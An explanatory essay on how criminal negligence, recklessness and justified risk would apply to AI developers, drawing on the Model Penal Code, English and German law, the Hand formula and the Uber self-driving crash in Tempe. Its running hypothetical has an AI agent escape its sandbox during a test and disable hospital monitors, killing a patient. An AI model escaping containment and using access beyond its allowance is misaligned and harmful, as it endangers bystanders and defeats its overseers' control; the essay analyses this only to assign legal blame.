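# Criminal negligence in AI development: when the risk of a test becomes a crime

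## How do carelessness, criminal negligence and recklessness differ?

Criminal negligence is failing to notice a serious risk that a reasonable person would have noticed, when the conduct falls so far below the expected standard that it deserves punishment. Courts developed the idea mostly in cases about doctors and drivers. It now matters to AI developers (the companies that build, train, test or release AI systems) because their experiments can harm people who never agreed to take part. The law can treat the risk of that harm as acceptable, as a civil wrong that the developer must pay for, or as a crime.

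Whether conduct is careless, criminally negligent or reckless depends mainly on what the people in charge knew, what they should have known, and how far their conduct fell short of reasonable care. *Artificial Guilt*, Just Security's guide for lawyers on criminal liability and generative AI, explains that a crime generally requires a wrongful act together with a culpable state of mind, which lawyers call mens rea. Negligence is an unusual form of mens rea because the negligent person is at fault for not thinking of the risk.

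### A laboratory test that goes wrong

Suppose a laboratory is testing an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by taking actions on a computer with little supervision. The agent must find security holes in a set of dummy machines. The laboratory runs the test in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that should keep the agent from reaching outside systems. The agent gets out, reaches a hospital's network and switches off the monitors on a ward. A patient's heart stops, no alarm sounds, and the patient dies.

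The agent cannot stand trial. As Krook (2026) points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, it has no legal personhood and no guilty mind, so any criminal fault has to lie with people. The obvious person is the director who designed the test and ordered it to run. Whether her fault also counts as the company's is a separate matter. To compare the kinds of fault, we can keep the escape and the death fixed and change only what she knew and did.

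In the mildest version, the agent escapes through a flaw that nobody knew about, in software that every careful laboratory uses. The director had tested the sandbox, limited what the agent could do and assigned someone to watch it. This is an accident and nobody has committed a crime, and the patient's family can probably recover money only under strict liability. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) explains that strict liability usually attaches to a particular source of danger, however careful its owner was. Even this version leaves some room for argument, because an agent whose job is to find unknown flaws may well find one in its own sandbox, and a careful director might have planned for that.

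Now suppose the software's maker had published a fix three weeks earlier. Careful laboratories installed it within days, but the director put it on a list and forgot about it. She failed to take reasonable care, which is civil negligence, and the family can sue for damages. An American or English prosecutor would probably not bring charges.

Change the fact again: the sandbox had never been closed. Whoever set up the machines left an ordinary internet connection open, a five-minute check would have revealed it, and nobody made the check. Logs from earlier runs, which showed the agent inside the hospital's network, sat unread in the director's inbox for a week. She honestly believed that the sandbox was sealed. A jury could call this criminal negligence. She still did not see the danger, exactly as in the case of the forgotten fix, but the danger was now far plainer and she needed to do very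 little to see it. (If she left the logs unread because she suspected what was in them, a court may treat her as though she knew.)

Next, she reads the logs and understands that the agent has been inside a hospital's machines and that a patient could die. With a demonstration due on Friday, she lets the test run anyway. She is reckless because she was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and decided to take it.

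Two mental states are more culpable than recklessness, and most people would call both of them intent. The director acts knowingly if she is practically certain that the run will kill someone, and purposely if she sends the agent to the hospital in order to kill the patient. The death is murder in either case, and using an AI agent to cause it is no defense.

### The American definitions

The usual American wording comes from the Model Penal Code, a model statute published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars. The Code is not itself law, but state legislatures copied it, some closely and some in part. Antill writes in *Fitting the Model Penal Code into a Reasons-Responsiveness Picture of Culpability* that its four levels of fault (purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence) are dominant in American criminal law. The Institute has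 since revised other parts of the Code, but its commentators on The ALI Adviser see little evidence that the section on fault needs revision.

UMKC's reprint of the *Model Penal Code* defines a reckless person as one who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" (section 2.02(2)(c)) and a negligent person as one who "should be aware" of such a risk (section 2.02(2)(d)). Both definitions also require a "gross deviation" from a proper standard of conduct. Each therefore has four parts: the risk, the defendant's awareness of it, the lack of a justification, and the size of the departure from proper conduct.

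The Code does not set a number for a "substantial" risk, but it does require the risk to be of the thing the offence is about. For homicide, that is a death. A director who should have foreseen only stolen passwords was not negligent about the patient's life, even if she was careless about the passwords. This requirement excludes many software failures from the law of homicide.

Recklessness differs from criminal negligence in that the reckless person was aware of the risk. Whether the director was reckless or negligent can depend on a single fact, such as whether she opened an email. Prosecutors seldom have a confession that the defendant knew of the risk, so they rely on circumstantial evidence, especially warnings. Just Security gives the example of *People v. Knoller*, a California case about two large dogs that killed a neighbour in the hallway of an apartment building. Marjorie Knoller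 and her husband had been through about 30 earlier incidents in which the dogs were out of control or threatened people and other dogs. People had advised her to muzzle and train them. She admitted that she was not strong enough to hold them, yet she kept walking them through the building without muzzles. The jury convicted her of second-degree murade and involuntary manslaughter. The appeals were about what exactly she had to be aware of, and the California Supreme Court decided that she had to know her conduct endangered another person's life.

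That case went beyond ordinary recklessness. The Model Penal Code similarly treats a reckless killing as murder when the circumstances show extreme indifference to human life. *Knoller* also exposes an ambiguity in the Code's definition of recklessness, which leaves unclear whether the defendant must realise that the risk is substantial or need only know of a risk that is in fact substantial. Suppose the director reads the logs and sincerely concludes that the chance of a repeat is one in a million, when any competent engineer would have put it at one in ten. The better view is probably that her belief, if the jury accepts that it was sincere, points towards negligence rather than recklessness, because she never consciously took a one-in-ten risk.

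A risk is unjustifiable when the reasons for taking it do not outweigh it. Under the Code, the nature and purpose of the conduct matter, so a jury may consider what the test was for.

Failing to meet the standard of a reasonable person is enough for civil damages, but a conviction requires a gross deviation from that standard. New Jersey's criminal code, for example, in Justia's *2022 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2022), adopts the Model Penal Code's definition and adds that "negligently" does not have the meaning it has in civil cases. To decide whether a defendant was negligent, the jury asks how far her failure to perceive the risk departs from the care a reasonable person would take. The test for recklessness is slightly different, because the jury asks how far her decision to run the risk departs from what a law-abiding person would do. Under both tests, the jury considers the defendant's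 situation and the circumstances known to her, so an expert's knowledge counts against her. The director knows what her agent can do, and a reasonable person with that knowledge would worry about an open connection sooner than a layman would.

The penalty depends on the level of fault. In the homicide provisions, which Open Casebook's *Appendix* reprints, a reckless killing is manslaughter, a second-degree felony, and a negligent killing is negligent homicide, a third-degree felony. The Code's ordinary maximum prison terms for these are ten and five years. Under section 2.02(3), if the definition of an offence does not specify a level of fault, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness. Negligence is therefore enough only where the legislature has written it into the definition, which legislatures have not done for most offences.

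### England and Germany

England has no such code. Judges built its main crime of carelessness, gross negligence manslaughter, case by case, and the modern test comes from *R v Adomako*, a 1994 House of Lords case. Adomako was an anaesthetist. During an eye operation, his patient's oxygen tube became disconnected, and he failed to respond to obvious signs that the patient had stopped breathing. Everyone accepted that he had been negligent, but not that he had committed a crime. The House of Lords held that he had. Under Lord Mackay's test, the jury decides whether, given the risk of death, the conduct was "so bad in all the circumstances" as to be criminal.

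The leading application is the Court of Appeal's *Misra & Anor, R v* (2004). Sean Phillips, a healthy man of 31, had an operation on a knee tendon in Southampton in June 2000, and the wound became infected. Over the weekend his temperature passed 39 degrees, his pulse ran as high as 148 and his blood pressure stayed low. The two junior doctors in charge of him, Amit Misra and Rajeev Srivastava, did not diagnose an infection or call a senior colleague. Blood results that pointed to kidney damage and possible infection were on the hospital computer by 9.47 on Saturday evening, but nobody opened them until late on Sunday. Phillips died on Tuesday. One expert said he would consider failing a third-year medical student who missed those signs.

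Both doctors said that they had done their best and had not realised how ill the patient was. English law does not require proof that they had realised this. The prosecution has to show that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, that the breach exposed the victim to a risk of death and caused the death, and that the breach was gross. The trial judge told the jurors that even very serious mistakes were "nowhere near enough", and that they should look for conduct that was "truly exceptionally bad". They convicted both doctors, who each received a suspended sentence of 18 months. The Court of Appeal confirmed that the risk must be one of death, and that a risk of serious injury is not enough. Evidence of the defendant's state of mind is relevant and may be critical, but the prosecution can succeed without it.

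The doctors' main argument on appeal was that the test is circular. A jury must convict if the negligence was bad enough to be a crime, so nobody can know beforehand what the crime is. The judges answered that the jury decides only whether the negligence was gross, and that gross negligence is a crime as a result. They added that juries decide comparable questions every day, such as whether someone acted dishonestly or drove far below the standard of a careful driver. They conceded that a lawyer could explain the principle to a client but could not predict how a jury would apply it to the facts. This seems a good answer for medicine, where a jury can compare a doctor's conduct with charts, textbooks and what a student ought to know. It is weaker in a young field, where jurors deciding how far the director's sandbox fell short of a proper one would have much less to compare it with.

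Recklessness in England, by contrast, depends on what the defendant was aware of. For two decades, a person who damaged property could be reckless by giving no thought to an obvious risk. The House of Lords ended that in 2003 in *R v G*. Two boys, aged 11 and 12, had set fire to newspapers behind a shop and expected the flames to go out by themselves, but the fire spread and did about £1 million of damage. The House of Lords quashed their convictions, because a person is reckless only if he is aware of a risk and it is unreasonable, in the circumstances known to him, to take it. Lord Bingham defended the principle that conviction of a serious crime should depend on a culpable state of mind. Counsel for one of the doctors in *Misra* used that principle to challenge the older crime of gross negligence manslaughter, but failed because *R v G* concerned the statute on criminal damage.

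The English and American categories do not match exactly. English recklessness is somewhat wider than the Model Penal Code's because it does not separately require a gross deviation. The director who never opened her logs could also face a more serious conviction in England, for manslaughter, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Under the Code, her crime would be negligent homicide.

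German law has no general category of recklessness, and its criminal code punishes only intentional conduct unless a provision expressly extends to negligence. German lawyers distinguish two kinds of negligence. In unconscious negligence, the person does not see the danger, though she could and should have. In conscious negligence, she sees that harm is possible but trusts, without good reason, that it will not happen. If she sees the danger and resigns herself to it, she has conditional intent, which counts as intent. The director who read the logs might therefore be guilty of negligent killing if she really trusted that no harm would happen, or of an intentional killing if she did not care. An American jury could find her reckless in both cases.

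The more practical difference is that the German offences of negligent killing and negligent bodily injury do not require gross negligence. A German director could be convicted for forgetting the software fix if someone with the director's abilities could have foreseen and avoided the death. In the United States, the same slip might only make the laboratory liable for damages. The maximum sentence for negligent killing in Germany is five years in prison, although courts may impose only a fine.

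### When nobody dies

Suppose a nurse happens to walk past, and the patient survives with brain damage. The criminal case against the merely negligent director would then fail in much of the English-speaking world. Under the Model Penal Code, negligently injuring someone is assault only if done with a deadly weapon. A reckless director would be guilty of simple assault under the Code, a misdemeanour. England has no general offence of causing injury by gross negligence, but Germany punishes negligent injury with up to three years' imprisonment or a fine.

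If the agent leaves the hospital alone and wipes a bookseller's customer files, even the reckless director may escape liability under the Code's general offences. The Code's property-damage offence, criminal mischief, protects tangible property, and negligence is enough only if the defendant was using fire, explosives or similarly dangerous means. The drafters chose those limits to keep business disputes in the civil courts. Computer-crime statutes cover some of the remaining cases, but the main American federal one is mostly about people who knowingly or intentionally access someone else's computer, so it fits poorly with a director who wanted her agent to stay contained.

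Liability for these crimes of carelessness depends a good deal on luck. The defendant's conduct is the same whether or not the nurse walks past, and only the outcome makes it a crime or decides how serious a crime it is. Endangerment offences, by contrast, punish the creation of a danger, even if nobody is hurt. Section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code makes it a misdemeanour to engage recklessly in conduct that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". Pennsylvania has enacted those words in Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Recklessly endangering another person*. The words "may place" can widen the offence. In the North Dakota case that Justia's *State v. Meier* reports, the court read its state's version to cover a defendant who created the potential for harm even though nobody was actually in danger. New York State Senate's *Reckless endangerment in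 the first degree* sets out a felony version for reckless conduct that creates a grave risk of death and shows a depraved indifference to human life.

The reckless director could be guilty of endangerment from the moment she let the test run, even if the agent never reached the ward. Section 211.2 requires recklessness, so the director who never opened her logs could not be guilty of this offence. The offence also doesn't cover the bookseller's case, because it requires a danger of death or serious injury.

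Some states also punish people for creating larger-scale risks. In ELR's *Commonwealth v. Scatena* (1985), a Pennsylvania case, the defendants had poured large quantities of hazardous waste into an abandoned mine that drained into a major public water supply. The government contained much of the pollution, but this did not affect the conviction for risking a catastrophe, because the offence lay in creating the risk. New Jersey has a comparable crime of recklessly creating a risk of widespread injury or damage. New Jersey Courts' *Recklessly Risking Widespread Injury or Damage* (2005) instructs juries that a person commits this crime "even if no such injury or damage occurs".

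Whether such statutes would cover an escaped AI agent is uncertain. In Pennsylvania, risking a catastrophe through "fire, explosives or other dangerous means" is a third-degree felony, according to FindLaw's *Causing or risking catastrophe*. The Model Penal Code lists floods, collapsing buildings and poison gas, among others, and then any other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage. A prosecutor could reasonably argue that this last category includes software that disables hospitals. The defence could reasonably reply that everything else on the list is a physical force or substance, and that courts should read criminal statutes narrowly.

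Britain's law on health and safety at work has a broader rule. An employer commits an offence if it exposes people it does not employ to health or safety risks that it could reasonably have avoided. The prosecution does not have to prove recklessness or an injury.

### Proof and cause

A family that sues the laboratory must show that its case is more likely true than not. A prosecutor must prove every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt or, as English judges put it, make the jury sure. This difference alone can decide a case. At the *Misra* trial, one expert, Dr Wilcox, thought that Phillips would probably have lived with proper treatment by early Sunday afternoon, but was not sure. That opinion might have won a civil claim, but for the criminal charge it mattered that Wilcox was as certain as one could be that treatment at noon on Saturday would have saved him.

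The first test of causation is whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. If the patient on the ward would have died even with every monitor working, the director did not cause the death. The trial judge in *Misra* told the jury to acquit if it was not sure that Phillips would have survived with good care. The doctors' failings had to be a substantial cause of the death, but not necessarily the sole or main one.

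But-for causation reaches very far, so lawmakers limit it. For crimes of recklessness and negligence, section 2.03(3) of the Model Penal Code generally requires the actual result to be within the risk that the defendant saw or should have seen. It does not matter if a different person suffered or the harm was smaller than expected. If the harm was of the kind to be expected, the prosecution can still succeed unless it came about in too remote or accidental a way. A director who ignored a danger to one hospital's patients is therefore responsible for a death at another, but one who ignored a danger to a bookseller's files is probably not responsible for a death that results.

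| Level of fault | What the claimant or prosecutor must prove | Usual consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | No fault to prove; under strict liability, only the harm and its cause | None, or damages or a fine where strict liability applies |
| Civil negligence | A failure to take reasonable care that caused the harm | Damages; in Germany also a possible conviction if someone dies or is injured |
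| Criminal negligence | A failure to notice a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in gross deviation from reasonable care | If someone dies, negligent homicide (Model Penal Code) or gross negligence manslaughter (England); otherwise seldom a crime |
| Recklessness | Awareness of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and a decision to take it; under the Model Penal Code, also a gross deviation | Manslaughter if someone dies, assault if someone is injured, endangerment if people were only at risk of death or serious injury |
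| Knowledge | Practical certainty that the conduct would cause the result | Murder if someone dies |
| Purpose | A conscious aim to cause the result | Murder if someone dies; attempted murder if the victim survives |

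## When is the risk of an experiment justified?

A laboratory that tests AI agents can never rule out an escape, and the law does not require it to. Surgeons, drivers and aircraft makers also know that their work will sometimes kill people, but they commit no wrong if they take proper care. A risk is justified if the reasons for taking it are good enough. American lawyers have a formula for this in civil cases, and the definitions of recklessness and criminal negligence use the word "unjustifiable" for a similar idea.

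### The Hand formula

The formula comes from a dispute about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke from her moorings in New York harbour after a tug's crew adjusted the lines. She drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her hull, and she sank with a cargo of flour. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have saved her, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Her attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before she broke loose.

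In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a barge owner wanted compensation, and the court had to decide whether the owner had been careless too. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the duty to guard against an accident depends on the probability of the accident (P), the loss it would cause (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is at fault if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the probability multiplied by the loss, or B < P × L. A storm or a crowded harbour increases the expected loss. Hand also considered the burden on the bargee, writing that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The court decided that the owner should have kept someone aboard during daylight working hours because the harbour was so busy with wartime traffic, and it reduced the compensation.

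*Operational Agency* (2026) explains that, for an AI developer, B in Hand's formula is the cost and effort of safeguards such as content filters and human oversight. Suppose that completely isolating the director's test would cost $2 million, and that an escape would cost other people $500 million. Isolation is worth paying for once the chance of an escape exceeds 0.4%, because 0.4% of $500 million is $2 million.

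| Chance of an escape | Expected loss | Expected loss divided by the cost of isolation | Likely judgment if the laboratory does not isolate the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.5 million | 0.25 | Reasonable care, if the laboratory takes the cheaper precautions |
| 1% | $5 million | 2.5 | Civil negligence |
| 20% | $100 million | 50 | Civil negligence, and an argument for a gross deviation |

At 0.1% the laboratory may skip the isolation, but it still has to take any precaution that costs less than it saves. A $50,000 monitoring system that halved the risk would save $250,000, so the laboratory should buy it. Even at 1%, the laboratory could reasonably decline to spend $2 million on isolation if it would prevent only a third of escapes, because it would then save only about $1.7 million.

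The result at 1% agrees with what some tort scholars expect courts to decide. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) imagine a company's researchers prompting a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages property around the world. The three scholars think it plausible that the company would be liable under existing negligence law.

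If the probability of harm is 20%, the expected loss is fifty times the cost of preventing it, and a prosecutor could call taking that risk a gross deviation from reasonable care. For a homicide charge, the $500 million in harm would have to include deaths.

### Why there is no fixed ratio

No court uses a ratio such as ten to one to mark the border of the criminal law, and Hand himself came to distrust the arithmetic. In *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), a passenger sued a driver whose truck had skidded on ice at more than 50 miles an hour. Vermont law required the passenger to prove gross negligence, which Hand distinguished from ordinary negligence by the higher risk that the driver imposes. He treated the precaution and the possible injuries as the same in both, and looked only at the probability of injury. The driver had mistaken ice for water on an April night, which Hand considered the sort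 of carelessness that everyone falls into. He contrasted it with an earlier case in which a driver sped off a bridge into loose sand on a high embankment, although he had just been over the road and a flare marked the danger.

Hand could say only that the difference seemed enough to put the cases in separate classes. He wrote that nobody ever has the statistics to estimate the probability, that the possible injuries vary too much to measure, and that attempts to quantify the formula are therefore "illusory". The formula is useful for directing attention to whichever factor decides the case.

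A fixed ratio would also ignore scale. Someone who declines to spend $1 on a padlock to prevent an expected theft of $50 has the same ratio as the director at 20%, and nobody would prosecute him. A 1999 draft of the American Law Institute's summary of tort law treated a person who knew of a risk as reckless if the burden of avoiding it was so slight, relative to the risk, that ignoring it showed indifference. In *Intent and Recklessness in Tort*, Henderson and Twerski (2001) welcomed the comparison with the burden, but doubted that creating a small risk should count as reckless and suggested a minimum size for the risk.

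Wright (2003), *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, goes further and argues that the formula matters much less in court than in law schools. Wright counts only eleven opinions in which Hand mentioned the test during five decades as a federal judge, and notes that standard jury instructions almost never include it. So the worked figures are best read as an argument a lawyer might put to a jury.

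### What makes a risk unjustifiable

Juries get even less numerical guidance under the criminal standard. In *People v. Hall* (2000), the Colorado Supreme Court considered the case of Nathan Hall, a lift operator and former ski racer who skied straight down a bumpy slope at Vail on the last day of the 1997 season. Witnesses said he was going very fast and out of control. He flew off a knoll and hit another skier, Allen Cobb, hard enough to fracture the thickest part of Cobb's skull. A lower court had found no case for reckless manslaughter, reasoning that skiing too fast is less than 50% likely to kill anyone.

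The Supreme Court rejected the 50% threshold and sent Hall to trial. Whether a risk is substantial depends on both the likelihood and the size of the harm. A man who points a revolver at someone's head with one bullet in the chambers, and pulls the trigger, takes a substantial risk of killing although the odds are no better than one in six. The director could not defend a 20% risk of deaths by saying that they probably would not happen. (A jury later acquitted Hall of manslaughter and convicted him of criminally negligent homicide.)

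The purpose of the conduct can justify even a substantial risk. The judges' example was an operation with a 75% chance of killing a patient who will certainly die without it. The surgeon takes a far greater risk than the man with the revolver, but is not reckless, because the operation is the patient's best chance of survival.

The court also warned against describing the conduct too generally. Driving a truck is usually acceptable, but driving one with failing brakes on a highway may not be. Similarly, a developer who says "we were testing a model" leaves out the details that determine how risky the test was. The jury would want to know whether the developer was justified in testing an agent with those particular abilities on that particular connection.

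### A thousand small risks

The figures so far are for a single run, but laboratories may run a test thousands of times. If each run has a 0.1% chance of an escape and the runs are independent, the chance that 1,000 runs all stay contained is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one escape is about 63%.

Whether the laboratory should then pay for isolation depends on what the $2 million buys. If it isolates only one run, isolating all thousand would cost $2 billion, against expected losses of about $500 million, and the laboratory could refuse. If it buys a sealed facility that serves every run, it is worth the money for any programme of five runs or more. A director who approves each run separately, comparing $2 million with $0.5 million, would wrongly reject that facility every time.

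Real runs are seldom independent. If the 0.1% reflects uncertainty about whether the sandbox has a hole that any agent would find, a thousand runs are hardly riskier than one. But if the later agents are more capable than the first, the risk could exceed 63%.

With 10,000 independent runs, an escape becomes practically certain. Courts would probably still decline to treat this as knowledge, or as murder if people were sure to die, although it seems to fit the definitions. Henderson and Twerski reject a similar argument in tort law, that a manufacturer intends injuries because it knows that a few of its hundreds of thousands of products will be defective. They argue that selling products is too broad a course of conduct, and that the certainty must concern the result of a particular act. Criminal courts have at least as much reason for caution, since otherwise every large carmaker would be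 guilty of murder. The total risk still counts towards negligence or recklessness, because the decision not to buy the sealed facility is a single decision about the whole programme.

### Permitted risk in German law

German lawyers explain the carmaker's innocence by the doctrine of permitted risk (*erlaubtes Risiko*). A person who causes a death is not guilty of negligent killing if the law permits the danger she created. The standard example is road traffic. Everyone knows that traffic will kill people this year, but a driver who follows the rules and hits a pedestrian who steps out without warning has committed no crime. The court does not ask whether her journey was worth the risk, because the legislature has already accepted the dangers of traffic for the sake of its benefits, on conditions such as speed limits, licences and inspections.

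A German court therefore begins with the rules for the activity, which may be statutes, official permits or technical standards. Whether the defendant followed them is strong evidence of whether she was negligent, but it is not conclusive. For example, a driver who sees a child running towards the road must brake even if she is below the speed limit. Where there are no specific rules, the court asks what a conscientious and prudent member of the defendant's trade would have done in her position, and it expects more care as the danger grows.

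The doctrine would protect a director whose agent escaped through a flaw that nobody could have known about, because some danger remains however careful she is. It gives her less help in deciding beforehand how much care is enough. Drivers have speed limits, but AI agents are so new that few detailed rules exist, and a court would have to ask what a prudent developer would have done. That requires much the same weighing as the American standards. Industry practice cannot settle the question by itself, because a whole industry can be careless.

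### Volunteers and bystanders

Most people on the road benefit from traffic, and most drivers endanger others about as much as others endanger them. But the patient on the hospital ward gets nothing from the director's test and had no say in it. The Hand formula doesn't reflect this difference, because it gives the same result whoever bears the loss.

Wright thinks this is why ordinary people and juries reject the formula. People generally consider it unjust to expose others to substantial risks they have not accepted merely for one's own benefit, even if one gains more than they lose. Wright reads an early (1934) version of the Institute's summary as excusing the inherent risks of a valuable activity only under strict conditions. The risks must not be too serious, and they must be necessary for a benefit wanted by the people at risk or by everyone in society. The defendant must also have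 reduced the risks as far as feasible without significantly impairing the benefit, and the benefit must significantly outweigh them. A director who leaves an internet connection open fails these conditions however valuable her research is, because closing the connection would not have spoiled the research.

*The Disaggregated Hand Formula* tries to repair the formula by comparing individuals before comparing totals. Ford argued that an $11 safety feature for its Pinto car would cost a total of $137 million and prevent only $49.5 million in losses, but the jury still found the company negligent. To explain the verdict, the article argues that we should first compare the largest burden on any one person with the expected loss of the person most at risk. In the Pinto case, a few dollars per car is very little beside a driver's risk of burning to death.

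The method helps less with an escaped agent, whose victims could be almost anyone. Suppose the $500 million loss consists of 50 deaths among a million hospital patients, with each life valued at $10 million. At a 1% chance of escape, each patient has a one in two million chance of dying, which comes to $5 under the formula. If the laboratory passes the cost of isolation on to a million customers, each pays $2. The individual stakes are about equal, so the decision has to rest on the totals.

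A volunteer's consent affects which risks are justified, though consent does not generally excuse killing someone. The Model Penal Code accepts consent to the foreseeable hazards of a lawful sport or other lawful joint activity. Employees who let an agent act on their own accounts accept some risk to those accounts, provided they know what the agent can do.

Research on human subjects has the most developed rules on this point. Under the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which judges wrote after trying Nazi doctors, voluntary consent is essential and the risk should never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem. The main American regulation, known as the Common Rule, requires a review board to check that researchers obtain informed consent, minimise the risks, and keep them reasonable in relation to any benefit to the subjects and the importance of the knowledge. Consent and benefit are separate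 requirements, so researchers may not expose willing volunteers to pointless danger, and they ordinarily need consent even when the discovery would be important.

Even careful research can seriously injure volunteers. In 2006, six healthy men in London suffered multiple organ failure after receiving an antibody called TGN1412 in its first human trial. The regulator attributed the injuries to an unpredicted effect of the drug, and nobody was prosecuted.

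The exceptions to consent are narrow. A board may waive consent for some studies whose risks are minimal, roughly those of daily life. American rules also allow some emergency research on patients who cannot consent, but only if the patients themselves stand to benefit and the researchers have consulted the community. The patient on the ward would fit neither exception. But she is not legally a human subject, because these rules protect the people whom researchers study. The Common Rule also mostly covers federally funded work.

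A developer could not ask everyone for consent, since an agent on the internet might reach anybody. The fairest substitute is probably a standard of minimal risk, under which a test should not add noticeably to the dangers bystanders already face. A developer should need a much stronger reason to go beyond that.

### When nobody knows the odds

This weighing assumes that someone can estimate the probability of an escape. A new kind of agent may have no record on which to base an estimate, a problem Hand complained about even with trucks.

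In the worked example, the director needs to know only whether the chance of an escape is above or below 0.4%. If she cannot tell, she has a reason to test in safer conditions first. About 750 runs without an escape would give her 95% confidence that the chance is below 0.4%, as long as the runs were independent and resembled the real test. She would have to start the count again for a more capable model.

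Developers may also have better evidence than Hand's truck drivers did. *Operational Agency* suggests that an AI system's own risk assessments could supply the formula's estimates of probability and loss, and that claimants could obtain the assessments in litigation. A system's estimates of its own behaviour may be wrong, so a court would want to see how accurate its earlier estimates had been.

Courts must also avoid inferring that an accident was likely because it happened. Simons (2002) explains in *Dimensions of Negligence in Criminal and Tort Law* that negligence depends on foresight rather than hindsight. An escape on the first run does not prove that the director should have expected one. Missing risk figures may hurt a developer in a civil case if it had the means to obtain them, but they help the defence in a criminal case because the standard of proof is higher.

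### The argument from AI's benefits

Developers also have an interest in the answer, because they gain from a fast test while other people bear most of the loss. A laboratory worth $50 million cannot pay out more than that, so its expected loss from a 1% chance of an escape is only about $500,000, and it would not spend $2 million on isolation. Van der Merwe and colleagues make the general point that damages cannot give a company enough financial incentive to avoid harms larger than its resources. The legal standard avoids this problem because L includes everyone's losses and a judge or jury weighs the risk, so the director's own belief that the test was worth the danger is not enough to justify it.

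A harder problem arises when the developer claims benefits for everyone, because a large enough claim would excuse any risk. Suppose the director says that her agent will speed up medical research, that each month of delay costs the world $1 billion, and that isolating the test would take a day. That day would cost about $33 million, which raises the burden of isolation from $2 million to $35 million. Skipping isolation now looks reasonable at a 1% chance of escape, though not at 20%. If she claims $10 billion a month, the burden is about $335 million, and skipping isolation looks reasonable even at 20%.

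The best reply is that the calculation should count only the benefits lost through the precaution. Isolating a test would at most delay a cure, and might not delay it at all if the staff can do other work while they wait. Similarly, the value of an operation can justify its unavoidable risks, but not the avoidable risk of using a dirty scalpel.

The director also has to discount the benefits she expects for uncertainty, as she does the losses. Krook points out that developers may claim to predict AI's benefits while their lawyers argue that its harms were impossible to foresee. A court should hold both claims to the same standard of evidence. Krook goes too far, however, in adding that several chief executives have admitted that AI's harms outweigh any benefits by saying it may end the world. A person can believe in a small chance of catastrophe and still expect more good than harm, and a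 general warning about AI is little evidence of the danger of a particular test.

The law of necessity, which sometimes excuses harming one person to save others, also limits which benefits can justify a risk. German law requires a present danger that the defendant cannot avert in another way, and the interest she protects must substantially outweigh the one she harms. The possibility that an AI agent might one day help find a cure would rarely meet these requirements.

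Some benefits are real and urgent enough to help justify a risk. If criminals were already using an unknown flaw to attack hospitals, and the director's agent was the quickest way to find it, a jury could accept a risk that it would reject in a product demonstration. The director would still have to explain why the test could not wait five minutes while someone checked the connection.

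## Who was prosecuted when self-driving cars killed?

In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first bystander to die in a test of a self-driving car. Prosecutors charged the employee in the driver's seat but not Uber, which ran the test. The case is probably the closest precedent for a criminal case over a dangerous AI experiment, although no court ever ruled on Uber's role.

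### The crash in Tempe

The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB does not assign legal blame, and Congress has barred litigants from using its reports in civil claims for damages.

The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's Advanced Technologies Group's own automated driving system. It was on its second lap of an 11-mile test loop, a little before ten at night. Rafaela Vasquez was the safety driver, responsible for watching the automated system and taking over if necessary. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. She had methamphetamine in her blood, which may have affected her judgment. Streetlights lit the road, and investigators found nothing that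 would have blocked Vasquez's view.

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. At the speed it was traveling, the car needed only about two seconds of full braking to stop, but its software never correctly classified her.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no path; not in the car's way |
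| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; recognised an emergency but held off braking |
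| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not calculate that she was moving steadily across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and assumed that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes. Uber had not programmed it to expect people to cross outside crosswalks, although its operators routinely saw people do so and were trained to watch for it.

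The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, but it did not brake. Uber had designed it to wait one second in such cases, because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The safety driver was supposed to step in during that second, but the car did not alert her when it began. Even after that second, Uber's design allowed hard braking only if it could prevent the collision altogether, not if it would only reduce the severity.

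The Volvo came with an emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with the factory system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an obvious interest in that result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. However, Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard car either missed it or slowed considerably.

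### One operator instead of two

Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to make notes on a laptop. After fitting a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, Uber gave both jobs to one person. It told investigators this let it run more test cars. Vasquez had begun her training in the second seat and switched to working alone in October.

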